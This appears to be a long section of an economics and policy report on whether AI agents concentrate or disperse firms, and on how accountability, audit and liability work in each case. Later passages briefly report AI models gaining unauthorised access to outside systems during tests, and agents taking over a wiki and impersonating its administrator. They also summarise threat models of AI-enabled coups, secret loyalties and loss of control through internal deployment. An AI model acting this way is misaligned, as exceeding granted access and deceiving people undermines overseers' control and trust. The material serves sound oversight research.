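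The difference between building AI and outsourcing it matters most for firm boundaries. Researchers who identify AI firms by the specialists those firms employ will miss firms that rent all their AI, while researchers who look at payments to AI companies will miss firms that run free models on their own computers. Researchers who look at specialists are therefore more likely to find that AI goes together with in-house work.

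Measures of AI adoption can also favour large firms. Indeed Hiring Lab counts a firm as an adopter if at least one of its job postings mentions AI. By that measure, half of the 1% of firms with the most postings have adopted AI, compared with almost 6% of all firms. But a firm with a thousand postings has many more chances to mention AI than a firm with one. The Census survey also finds much higher use in large firms, so the difference is probably real, though smaller than the postings suggest. It gives large firms a head start but does not show that their share of sales has grown.

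### Businesses without employees

One-person businesses were already spreading in the United States before generative AI, but they have since grown fastest in fields where AI is most useful. Palagashvili measured them using business applications with no sign of plans to hire. Between early 2024 and early 2026, these applications rose by 26.8% in sectors such as finance and professional services, and fell by 0.4% in construction and wholesale trade. Applications from likely employers fell by 6.4% in the first group of sectors.

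An application to start a business may never lead to a working one, but surveys of workers show a similar trend. In the ten occupations most exposed to AI, the number of self-employed people without staff rose by 20% between 2022–2023 and 2025. Among management consultants and similar analysts, the share working alone rose from 5.6% to 7.0% while the occupation as a whole grew. Palagashvili stresses that these patterns do not prove AI was the cause. Some people may have started a business because they could not find a job.

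The rise in solo work could be consistent with the fall in spending on freelancers if companies use AI for small tasks, such as short pieces of writing, while experienced consultants use it to work without an employer. Neither study tests this.

The number of one-person businesses is a poor measure of their share of sales. The Korea Daily's *AI-driven Entrepreneurship Boosts One-person Business Growth* reports that the United States had 29.8 million businesses without employees in 2022. They generated $1.7 trillion, or about $57,000 each, and accounted for 6.8% of economic activity. If their number doubled and their average size stayed the same, they would still account for less than 14%.

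Working alone may also remain a disadvantage. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Generative AI Expands Solo Entrepreneurial Entry, Yet Team Advantage Persists*, studied more than 160,000 launches on Product Hunt, a website where users rank new products. Solo founders accounted for a disproportionate share of the increase in launches after ChatGPT, but teams continued to dominate the top ranks.

### Building software instead of buying it

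Software is the product that AI could most easily let companies make instead of buy, because agents can now write much of the code. American software shares fell by about 25% in the first quarter of 2026, as investors feared that companies would build software they used to rent. *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* argues that this fear is exaggerated. Running and maintaining software usually accounts for 60% to 80% of its lifetime cost. If writing a program is 30% of the cost and AI makes that part 80% cheaper, the total falls by only 24%. AI can reduce maintenance costs too, but vendors also benefit from it and can spread their costs over many customers.

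The paper predicts that companies will build simple internal tools and applications that set them apart from competitors, but will keep buying core systems, such as banking platforms, and software that has to meet strict regulations. It presents no data of its own.

Spending data give mixed evidence on whether AI is replacing other software. Liu's *Is AI Replacing SaaS?* uses a panel of companies that share their spending with the data firm YipitData. In 2025, mid-sized companies that had adopted AI early halved the share of their software budgets that went to three sellers of project-management tools, while other mid-sized companies cut it by about 20%. The mid-sized early adopters also spent fewer dollars on these tools, so larger AI bills don't fully explain the drop in share. But large early adopters spent more on the same tools, and mid-sized ones generally gave customer-support software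 a larger share of their budgets.

There were only 37 mid-sized early adopters and 18 large ones. A cancelled subscription also does not prove that a company built a replacement, since the company may have fewer employees who need the tool. A later study of 100 companies, YipitData's *AI Early Adopter Series*, finds that AI has made companies reluctant to spend more on rented software but has not yet led to the large cuts many analysts expected.

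Some companies are building their own software to replace products they rent. In Retool's *The build vs. buy shift*, 35% of teams said they had replaced functions of at least one rented product. But Retool sells tools for building software, and its 817 respondents were Retool customers and other builders. The drug maker Sanofi is cutting its use of the business software ServiceNow by 80% with agents it built itself, according to PYMNTS's *SMBs Swap Pricey SaaS Contracts for AI-Built Apps*.

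Vendors can respond by using their control over customers' data. PYMNTS reports that ServiceNow, SAP and Workday now require outside agents to use metered connections to reach that data. A company that builds its own agents may therefore still have to pay its old supplier, which is a form of hold-up if moving the data would be expensive.

Responsibility is another reason for companies to keep buying software. INSEAD Knowledge argues that large companies buy it partly to transfer risk, since the vendor supplies security certificates and legal indemnities. A company that builds its own software with AI has to answer for any faults itself, because providers of coding tools disclaim responsibility for the results. This fits Hydari and Muzaffar's view that a task moves outside the firm more easily when a supplier can share responsibility for it. The support is only indirect, because spending data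 do not record who reviews or signs off the work.

### The forecasts against the data

The table compares what each forecast predicts on the three measures with the evidence so far.

| | Headcount | Sales | Range of activities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many small firms and agents | Falls in most firms | Spread across specialists, apart from a few orchestrators | Narrows |
| Larger, more integrated firms | May rise or fall, because agents can replace staff | Concentrate in a few firms | Widens |
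| Work moves out, responsibility stays | No clear prediction | No clear prediction | Firms do less themselves but answer for as much as before |
| **Data so far** | Lower in AI start-ups, higher in firms that spend heavily on AI, and unchanged in most others | Often higher with AI, but with little evidence on whether small or large firms gain share | No clear trend: some firms build more software, lawyers have mostly stayed put, and the shift from freelancers to AI can be read either way |

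## Accountability and audit in a few very large firms

The company data do not yet show whether AI agents are concentrating work in fewer firms. If agents did have this effect, people harmed by an agent's decision would more often know whom to sue, and regulators would have fewer companies to watch. But dealings that now take place between firms would move inside them, where outsiders see much less. Both effects can be seen early at AI developers, because they already use powerful agents internally that nobody outside can buy.

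### Why a few large firms could be easier to hold responsible

If an insurer's own agents wrongly refuse a claim, the policyholder has one company to sue, and a court can order it to produce the whole file. A large firm is also more likely to be able to pay damages, which gives it more reason to be careful. Suppose a safeguard costs 100,000 and removes a 1% chance of causing 50 million in harm. It prevents 500,000 in expected harm, so it is worth buying. But a firm with assets of 2 million can lose at most 2 million, so its own expected loss is only 20,000 and it saves money by going without the safeguard.

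Checking work has fixed costs, which large firms can spread over more work. An audit department that costs 2 million a year adds 20 to the cost of each claim if the insurer handles 100,000 claims, but only 0.20 if it handles 10 million. Regulators also benefit from having fewer firms to oversee. A regulator with 100 inspectors could assign 20 to each of five firms, but if there were 2,000 firms, each inspector would have to cover 20.

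### How a firm checks its own work

Internal controls are the procedures a company uses to prevent and detect mistakes and fraud. At an insurer, one employee might approve a claim, a second release the payment, and a third compare the payments with the bank statement. Risk and compliance staff set limits on what each may approve and watch for breaches.

Internal auditors then test whether these procedures work. They are employees too, but they normally report to a committee of the board so that the managers they criticise cannot silence them. The board can dismiss the chief executive. An external auditor from a separate firm gives an opinion on the annual accounts. In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the top executives of listed companies to certify the accounts personally.

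An audit opinion covers a firm's accounts, which is less than many people assume. An insurer could treat policyholders unfairly and still have accurate accounts, so its own staff would do most of the checking of an AI agent's decisions. Many of their methods were designed for supervising people.

| Control | What it assumes | What agents change |
|---|---|---|
| Different employees approve and pay | A thief needs an accomplice | One person may control the instructions of both agents |
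| Managers vouch for their part of the accounts | Each knows the work and fears punishment | Fewer managers know the work first-hand |
| Auditors interview staff | Staff can describe what they really do | An agent's explanation may not match how it reached its decision |
| Auditors check a sample of files | Nobody can read them all | Another agent can read them all |

The first of these changes may matter most. If an insurer uses separate agents to approve and pay claims, but one administrator can rewrite both agents' instructions, that person can steal without an accomplice even though the two duties appear to be separate. An auditor therefore needs to know who can change the agents, as well as how many agents handle a claim.

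The last change is an improvement. Suppose 100 of an insurer's 100,000 claims contain a serious error. An auditor who reads 60 claims chosen at random has about a 6% chance of finding any of them. An agent could read all 100,000, although it might miss some errors, especially if it shares the weaknesses of the agents that made them.

### What outsiders would no longer see

When an insurer hires a contractor, their contract records what the contractor agreed to do, and the contractor's invoices record what it charged. Each company keeps its own copies, and their accounts should agree. If the insurer buys the contractor, the group's published accounts leave out sales between the two. As Williamson noted, disputes between them also stop reaching the courts.

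Agents' logs could be better records than the invoices they replace, because software can log every step. But a contractor with its own copy of a contract can contradict the insurer that hired it, whereas a single firm that uses agents decides which logs to keep and who may read them. A regulator can require the firm to keep the logs if the regulator knows they exist and has the expertise to use them.

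Outsiders would also have fewer firms to compare. If one of ten insurers refuses twice as many storm claims as the others, a regulator can ask why, but if a single insurer handles most claims, nobody knows what a normal rate of refusal would be. A faulty update to that insurer's agents would affect most policyholders at once, and few of them could switch to a rival without the same fault.

### Employees who can refuse or report

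Much of what outsiders learn about a company's misconduct comes from people who work there. In 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that leading developers were racing towards systems they might not be able to control, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026), a Chinese account of CNBC's reporting. A company that replaces its staff with agents has fewer people who could give such a warning.

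If each of *n* employees who know about a crime has a probability *p* of reporting it, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each person who knows has a 1% chance (*p*) of talking, the chance that at least one does is over 99% when 500 people know, 63% when 100 do, and 18% when 20 do. In practice people influence one another, and fear can keep a whole department silent. The calculation still explains why a plan that needs many helpers is hard to keep secret, even if each helper is very unlikely to talk.

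Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar apply this reasoning to political power in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). In the past, anyone trying to seize control of a country needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and their refusal could stop the attempt. Davidson and colleagues argue that AI could remove this check by doing the work of those people. They worry about AI systems loyal to the head of an organisation rather than to its rules, about secret loyalties built into AI systems, and about a small group having sole access to the most capable systems. A company far ahead of its rivals could present all three dangers.

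Developers could train agents to refuse illegal orders. If they succeeded, every copy would refuse, which no one can expect of a human workforce. But someone with enough control over training could remove the refusal, and unlike threatening staff, this might leave no witnesses. The safeguard therefore depends on requiring several people to approve changes to a model and on allowing outsiders to test it for hidden loyalties.

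Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe less dramatic ways that economic centralisation could concentrate political power. Large firms have more capacity to lobby, and they may control the AI systems people use to search for and summarise news, which would give them influence over public debate. Weaker incentives to build skills could also do harm in the longer run, because education is associated with political participation and stable democracy. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig stress that the result depends less on centralisation than on how societies make power accountable, and they call the effect on civic engagement an open question.

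Lobbying weakens the argument that a few firms are easier to regulate. The regulator would have fewer firms to watch, but each would have more reason to try to influence it. Suppose a looser rule would be worth 100 million to an industry and a lobbying campaign would cost 5 million. If the industry had five equal firms, each would gain 20 million and could pay for the whole campaign alone, whereas each of 5,000 equal firms would gain only 20,000.

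### Agents at work inside AI companies

Internal deployment means using an AI model inside the company that developed it, before or instead of releasing it. In a 2025 paper, the safety organisation Apollo Research warned that a model with the wrong aims could help build its successors and pass its faults on to them, until people lost control. It also warned that a company could gain great power from its internal systems without anyone outside noticing. Apollo recommended that developers extend their safety policies to internal use and share selected information about it with governments.

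Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covers models up to 15 July 2026, treats internal use as the more serious source of risk from misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. On that date, only Anthropic's own staff could use its most capable model. Anthropic says it conducts a review before each internal deployment, monitors what agents do afterwards, and uses barriers such as code review and sandboxes (closed environments for running software). The report also includes a review of the risk assessment, written by Anthropic's own model, Claude. Such a review may catch errors in the argument, but it cannot be an independent check on whether Claude is safe.

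A search of Anthropic's records shows both the strength and the weakness of oversight within one firm. Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside computer systems during cybersecurity tests, after a set-up mistake connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It missed a fourth because the search had overlooked some relevant transcripts, which staff found only while assembling records for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models.

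Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million, about 2%, for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The second search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. An investigator would have struggled to collect so many records from hundreds of separate firms. Yet the missing incident was found because an outsider was going to look, and the final check relied on the model under investigation.

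Companies may also keep incidents to themselves. *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue,” But Recent Developments Lead Increasingly-Concerned Researchers* (Moody, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board to work on tasks together. At times they impersonated one of its administrators. OpenAI seems to have known about this for months before the public did.

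### What the law requires for internal use

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, explicitly covers AI developers' internal use of their own models. The largest developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from this use, including the risk that a model will get around oversight. They must also send summaries of the assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule. The public has no right to see the summaries. The law protects certain employees who report catastrophic dangers, and large developers must give them an anonymous way to do so.

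SB 53 largely holds a company to its own written commitments. In Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the safety advocate Nathan Calvin complains that Anthropic supplemented its main safety policy with a weaker "frontier compliance framework" that contains nothing binding on internal deployment. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the company needed flexibility. A regulator cannot enforce commitments a company has not made, though the company may need that flexibility in a field that changes this fast.

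The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives developers a way to show they comply with the AI Act. Developers of the most capable models who sign it agree to assess risks throughout a model's life. They also agree to report to the EU's AI Office on how they have used the model, including to develop and oversee other models, and to make someone, such as a head of internal audit, responsible for checking that their risk management works.

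It is less clear whether the code applies to a model that a company uses only internally. The AI Act's duties generally apply to models that a developer places on the market. Its preamble exempts a model used purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A developer might claim this exemption for an agent that does AI research, but a regulator could answer that the research is essential to the developer's next product.

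Some limits on internal use are voluntary. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research on making models more capable. The wait gives staff time to find problems before a model can affect its successors, but Anthropic can shorten or drop it at any time.

### What an outside reviewer could see

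METR's reviews in October and November 2026 tested how much an outsider can learn about internal risks. The first, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. The reviewers' best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would show if the risk were higher.

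A conclusion that rests on models' limited capabilities may not last, because those capabilities are growing quickly. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

The reviewers' access differed, and so did what they could tell the public.

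| Review | What the reviewers saw | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment, by Jurkovic and colleagues | Only Anthropic's internal version of the report | Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but did neither |
| Risks from automated research, by METR | The internal report and extensive other private data | Anthropic could redact private information, but METR could describe every important redaction |
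| How much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, by METR | Extensive private data | Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative |

The internal report included examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and these led Jurkovic and colleagues to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Still, a company selects the evidence in its own report, and the October reviewers had no wider access to look for what was left out.

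By November METR had access to more information, but much of it was still withheld from its readers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) contained redactions, which Anthropic said were meant to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. However, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers had to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty.

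In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that outside investigators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that other scientists can judge both the investigators and their conclusions. Cotra also doubts that "audit" is yet the right word, because companies' safety claims are too vague to verify cleanly and there is no settled way to measure whether a model would try to escape control. A financial auditor, by contrast, can compare a company's accounts with detailed accounting standards.

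### Examiners inside banks

Amodei proposed in September 2026 that every leading AI company give outside evaluators lasting access like that of its own employees, citing bank supervision as a precedent. The following month Anthropic began giving METR such access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that evaluators should hold no shares in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially.

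Government examiners have long worked inside large banks, where they can use internal systems and question staff. Julie Andersen Hill, a specialist in banking law quoted by 凤凰网, says they can also order a bank to stop a line of business, limit its growth, force it to change its managers and, in extreme cases, close it. The evaluators Amodei proposed can investigate and report, but they cannot block the training or release of a model. Hill says evaluators look much like an internal compliance department if the AI company chooses them, controls what they see and may ignore their findings.

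*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it grants. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges thinks the independence rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR. But METR has published criticism that Anthropic is unlikely to have chosen, so its lack of formal power has not made it a mouthpiece.

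Legal power has not been enough for bank supervisors either. Hill notes that they have failed to prevent major collapses and that critics often accuse them afterwards of being too close to the banks. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, about three times the average for similar banks. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that its staff had not grasped how vulnerable the bank was and had been too slow to make it fix the problems they did find.

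Constant supervision is also expensive. Hill warns that it may favour large companies, which can afford it, over smaller competitors. A system designed to oversee a few very large firms could therefore help to keep the market concentrated.

Bank examiners can compel a bank to act, but they keep most of their findings confidential, so the public seldom learns of a problem in time to press for a remedy. METR publishes its conclusions but cannot force developers to act on them. A supervisor for AI developers could have the right to inspect their records, a duty to publish its main findings, and the power to halt an internal deployment. Halting one deployment would be a more credible threat than closing the company, especially if much of the economy had come to depend on its agents.

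## Accountability and audit across chains of suppliers and agents

An evaluator who works inside one large company can ask that company for all the records. If AI agents spread work across many small firms, an investigator has to collect records from each one, and anyone harmed may face several companies that blame one another. Suppose an insurer hires a contractor to handle its claims. The contractor's agent sends photographs to a second firm's agent, which estimates the damage using a third company's model, hosted in a fourth company's data centre.

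### What separate firms add to oversight

Every hand-over in this chain gives someone a reason to check the work, since the contractor doesn't want to pay for bad estimates or the insurer for bad decisions. Departments within a company also pass work to each other, but they can seldom reject what they receive or switch to another supplier. Hand-overs between companies also leave records on both sides, so neither company can change its own unnoticed.

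Buyers can also replace a bad supplier faster than they could reform one of their own departments. An insurer could split its claims at random between two contractors and compare their decisions. Dividing the work would also limit the damage from a failure. If ten contractors each handle a tenth of all claims and one installs a faulty update, the other 90% of claims are unaffected.

All this assumes that buyers can recognise bad work. In Anthropic's market experiment, people with weaker agents did not notice that they were getting worse deals. It also assumes that the firms' records together form a complete trail. If each firm has a 95% chance of keeping a complete record, and lapses are independent, the trail is complete 77% of the time for a chain of five firms and 60% of the time for a chain of ten. Ten contractors can also all fail at the same time if they rent the same model.

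### Harm with many authors

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) uses the phrase "problem of many hands" for the difficulty of tracing accountability through large systems of agents. In the insurer's chain, the estimating agent might give a figure of 900 and warn that the photographs were too dark for it to be sure. The contractor's agent drops the warning from its summary, finds that 900 is below the policy's minimum, and refuses the claim. The insurer checks a sample of refusals, but only for arithmetic. Everyone can say that they did their own job, even though the claim was refused on an uncertain estimate.

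Small suppliers may also be unable to pay for the harm they cause, which gives them less reason to prevent it. If a large company hands a risky step to a firm with assets of 2 million, and an accident does 50 million in harm, the victims may recover only 2 million unless the law lets them claim from someone else in the chain.

The hardest problem may be that no one sees the whole chain. The insurer has a contract with the contractor and may not know that the second firm exists. A regulator that asks the insurer for its file would get the refusal but not the warning about the photographs.

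### Fast-food outlets and the brand above them

Researchers can use fast-food chains to test how dispersing operations across firms affects compliance, because a brand often owns some of its outlets and licenses others to independent franchisees. Ji and Weil (2009), in *Does Ownership Structure Influence Regulatory Behavior?*, compared the two kinds of outlet at the 20 largest American fast-food brands, using 1,768 federal investigations from 2001 to 2005 into whether outlets paid the minimum wage and overtime. About 40% of the investigations found a violation.

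Ji and Weil measured back wages, the money an outlet should have paid its staff but did not. Franchised outlets owed about $1,022 more per investigation than company-owned ones. After allowing for brand, location, number of employees and local competition, they estimated the gap at $4,265, more than three times the average of $1,350 for all outlets.

They attribute the gap mainly to reputation. Suppose underpaying staff saves one outlet 5,000 but costs a chain of 100 outlets 20,000 in lost business, spread evenly. A franchisee with one outlet saves 5,000 and loses 200. A company that owns all 100 loses 15,000 overall, so it has good reason to stop its managers from underpaying staff. Consistent with this, only the very largest franchisees did not owe much more than company-owned outlets.

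The threat of inspection was too weak to close the gap because investigators reached only 0.76% of these brands' outlets a year. If an outlet underpaid its staff by $1,000 a year and, when caught, had to repay two years of underpayment plus an equal amount in damages, its expected bill would be about $30 a year.

The exact size of the gap is uncertain because only about 5% of the investigated outlets, around 90, were company-owned, and investigators chose outlets where they had complaints or expected trouble rather than sampling at random. Newer evidence points the same way. Costa, Schneider and Weil (2025), in *Franchising Job Quality Gap and the Effects of New Labor Standards*, surveyed fast-food workers between 2017 and 2024 and found worse pay, benefits and schedules at brands that rely on franchising. When 11 states made sick pay compulsory, the share of workers without it fell by 26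 percentage points more at these brands than at brands that run their own outlets. Legal duties therefore helped, although the survey still found widespread non-compliance. The comparison includes only six brands that do not franchise.

Franchises look better when compared with small unbranded businesses. Cappelli and Hamori (2008), in *Are Franchises Bad Employers?*, found that franchises offered better jobs than similar non-franchise businesses, after controlling for industry and size. *Labor Standards Compliance in Low-Wage Industries*, a Russell Sage Foundation summary of Weil's wider project, reports that branded businesses also tend to comply better with labor standards than unbranded ones. A brand owner therefore seems to restrain the small firms that operate under its brand, but less than if it owned them.

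The insurer's contractor is in much the same position as a franchisee. The policyholder sees the insurer's name on the refusal and may never learn the contractor's. An insurer or orchestrator with a reputation to protect will police what its customers notice but may overlook the rest. Franchise contracts set strict rules on operations, trademarks and record-keeping but left compliance with labour law to the franchisee. Ji and Weil report that the brands did not explicitly monitor that compliance.

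### Auditors chosen by the polluter

A buyer that cannot check a supplier itself can rely on an auditor, but the supplier often chooses and pays that auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested whether this arrangement distorts audit results in Gujarat, India, where the most polluting factories must submit a yearly audit of their emissions. Under rules that already looked strict, auditors needed a certificate, could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for a false report.

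The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. A random half, more or less, moved to a new system that changed four things.

| | Usual system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chooses | Random assignment |
| Payment | The plant pays, about 24,000 rupees on average | A central fund pays 45,000 rupees |
| Repeat measurements | None as a matter of routine | Independent engineers repeat 20% of readings, unannounced |
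| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees depending on accuracy |

The usual price of an audit was often too low to cover the cost of taking the measurements. Repeat tests showed that 29% of these audits wrongly put a plant's emissions within the legal limit, and suspiciously many of their readings fell just below it. According to *Unique study reduces pollution in India* (2013), a news report on the experiment, 59% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but the ordinary audits found only 7% of plants over it.

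Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, which implies a rate of about 6% instead of 29%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully on the plants where someone other than the plant had chosen and paid them. This is strong evidence that incentives caused the false reports, rather than a few dishonest auditors.

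Average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or 28% according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, and fell most at the dirtiest plants. These plants had the most to lose from an honest report, because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. In 2015 the regulator extended random assignment of auditors to the whole state, using software so that neither auditors nor officials could influence the assignments.

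Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as one package, so they cannot tell how much each contributed. They expect the changes to depend on one another. Higher pay alone would leave auditors free to take a bribe, and repeat tests alone would leave them competing for clients by being lenient. An auditor of AI agents has no agreed instrument for measuring whether a decision was right. An insurance regulator could still use repeat tests by having a second team decide a random 20% of claims again without seeing the agent's answer.

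### How an audit crosses from one firm to another

A payroll company with 500 customers cannot let 500 sets of auditors into its offices every year. Instead, it hires an independent accountant to examine its controls once and gives all its customers and their auditors the resulting service-organisation control (SOC) report. SOC 1 covers controls that affect customers' financial accounts. SOC 2 covers security and, if the supplier chooses, the availability of the service, the accuracy of processing, confidentiality and privacy.

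A type 1 report gives an opinion on whether the controls were well designed on a particular date. A type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six to twelve months. If the insurer's contractor had a type 2 report, the accountant would have tested, for example, whether only authorised staff changed the agent's instructions during that period.

This system spreads the cost of an audit over many customers, including small buyers that could not afford one alone. Its weaknesses matter more as chains grow longer. The report usually lists controls that customers are supposed to run, and its conclusions may not hold if customers don't run them. The supplier can also leave its own suppliers out of the examination, which accountants call the carve-out method. The contractor's report could then exclude both the firm that estimates damage and the company that built the model.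 To cover the whole chain, the insurer would need a report from every link, for overlapping periods.

The supplier chooses and pays the accountant who writes its SOC 2 report, as the plants in Gujarat did with their pollution auditors. There is reason to expect better results from SOC 2, because the customers who read the report want it to be accurate, while no buyer of cloth from a Gujarati textile mill depended on its pollution audit. But a customer that needs a report only to satisfy its own auditor may be content with the cheapest one. Even an accurate SOC 2 report offers little assurance that an agent's decisions are correct, because it describes how the supplier runs its systems.

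### Supervising the suppliers everyone shares

A regulator can sometimes inspect a supplier directly. In the European Union, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, gives financial supervisors this power over the most important technology suppliers to banks, insurers and investment firms. DORA also requires every financial firm to keep a register of its contracts for technology services. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) explains that the EU's three financial authorities collected these registers to find the suppliers on which the sector depends.

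The three EU supervisory authorities named 19 critical ICT suppliers under DORA in November 2025. They include Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft (TLT's *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA*), along with telecoms companies and data centre operators. Each has a lead overseer from one of the three authorities, according to RegTech Analyst's *Who are critical ICT third-party providers under DORA?*. The overseer can demand documents, inspect sites and recommend changes. If a supplier refuses to cooperate with an inquiry, the overseer can fine it up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day of delay, for up to six months.

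The registers partly address the problem that nobody sees the whole chain. A supervisor with all the registers can see that most insurers use the same data centre, which a single insurer cannot. The exercise also confirms that the many firms in a market may rely on the same few suppliers, as thousands of European financial firms turned out to do.

DORA leaves the financial firm fully responsible for meeting its legal duties, whoever does the work. *Redrawing the AI Map* predicts this division of work and responsibility where someone must defend the results. The overseer cannot order a supplier to follow its recommendations. As a last resort, national supervisors can require financial firms to stop using the supplier, but that threat is weak if the firms have no alternative supplier.

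The regime also fits large suppliers much better than small ones. The 2025 list included no specialist AI developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic, although supervisors can oversee some of the infrastructure their models use. A three-person firm that estimates damage for one contractor would never count as critical. If agents split work among thousands of such firms, supervisors would directly oversee the infrastructure the firms share but not the decisions the firms make.

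### Who pays when an agent causes harm

In law, an agent is a person who acts for someone else, the principal, and can bind the principal to a contract. An AI agent is not a person, so courts generally treat it as a tool of whoever uses it. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after the airline's chatbot gave the passenger wrong information about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

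The policyholder whose claim the contractor's agent refused has a similarly simple case. The insurer promised to pay valid claims, and it can't escape that promise by hiring someone else to decide them. If it has to pay, it can try to recover the money from the contractor. People who have no contract with the insurer are in a weaker position. Employers are usually liable for harm their employees cause at work, but much less often for harm caused by an independent contractor. Moving work out of the firm can therefore reduce what an injured stranger can claim from the company that ordered the work.

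Product liability offers another route, because it allows claims against the manufacturer. Traditionally it covered physical goods, and American courts are still deciding how far it applies to software. The EU's new Product Liability Directive counts software, including AI, as a product, and applies to products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless.

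Several of its rules suit long chains. The maker of a defective component can be liable along with the maker of the finished product, and the victim can recover the full amount from any liable company. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. Developers also remain liable for defects that their later updates introduce. The victim can therefore claim compensation without first working out which firm dropped the warning.

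But only people, not businesses, can seek compensation under the directive, and only for death, injury, medically recognised psychological damage, or damage to private property or data. If an agent wrongly certified a flooded house as safe and the wiring injured its owner, the directive could apply. It does not cover purely financial losses, such as those from a wrongly refused claim. Much of the work that companies hand to AI agents, such as purchasing, bookkeeping and lending, can cause large financial losses.

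The EU's AI Act divides duties between a provider, which develops an AI system and markets it under its own name, and a deployer, which uses the system in its work. For uses the Act classes as high-risk, the provider must manage risks, document the system, make it record events automatically and design it so that people can oversee it. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, keep the system's logs for at least six months and assign competent people to oversee it. A deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system, or puts its own name on it, takes on the provider's duties.

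These duties were due to start in August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them until December 2027, and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. They will apply when an insurer uses AI to price a person's life or health insurance, which counts as high-risk, but not when it uses AI to estimate water damage. Fines for breaches do not compensate victims, though a missing log might help a victim prove a claim under other laws.

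California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They may still argue that the harm was unforeseeable, that something else caused it, or that another party, such as a supplier, was also at fault. In a long supply chain, the victim may therefore still have to find out what each firm did.

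### Giving every agent an owner

To decide these claims, courts need to know whose agent did what. Current tools can establish which agent made a request but often not who authorised it. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, propose giving each agent signed digital credentials and a cryptographic identifier that works on every platform. For example, a marketplace might sign a credential stating that an agent had completed a hundred sales, and any later customer could verify the signature before trusting the agent.

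Their scheme allows disposable identifiers for short tasks and needs no central registry, so an investigator would find it hard to trace an agent that discarded its identity after each job. *Distributional AGI Safety*, published three months later by much of the same team, with Krier among the authors, is stricter. Before it could trade, each agent would need a permanent entry in a central directory, tied to its owner's verified legal identity. An agent created by another agent would also need an owner on record. This resembles the registration that Hadfield and Koh consider, and it would be more useful to courts than the earlier scheme. But whoever ran the directory could exclude a firm from the market, a considerable power in an economy that is supposed to be decentralised.

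Both papers also call for logs that nobody can alter without detection. In a common design, each new entry contains a short code calculated from the entry before it. If someone changed an old entry, its code would no longer match the one stored in the next entry, so an auditor could detect the tampering.

The design protects an entry only after someone has written it. A Gujarati auditor could have stored an invented pollution reading in a secure log. If the contractor's agent leaves the warning out of its summary, a tamper-proof copy of the summary will lack it too. A log is more useful when it holds both each agent's original message and the version the next agent acted on, so an auditor can compare them.

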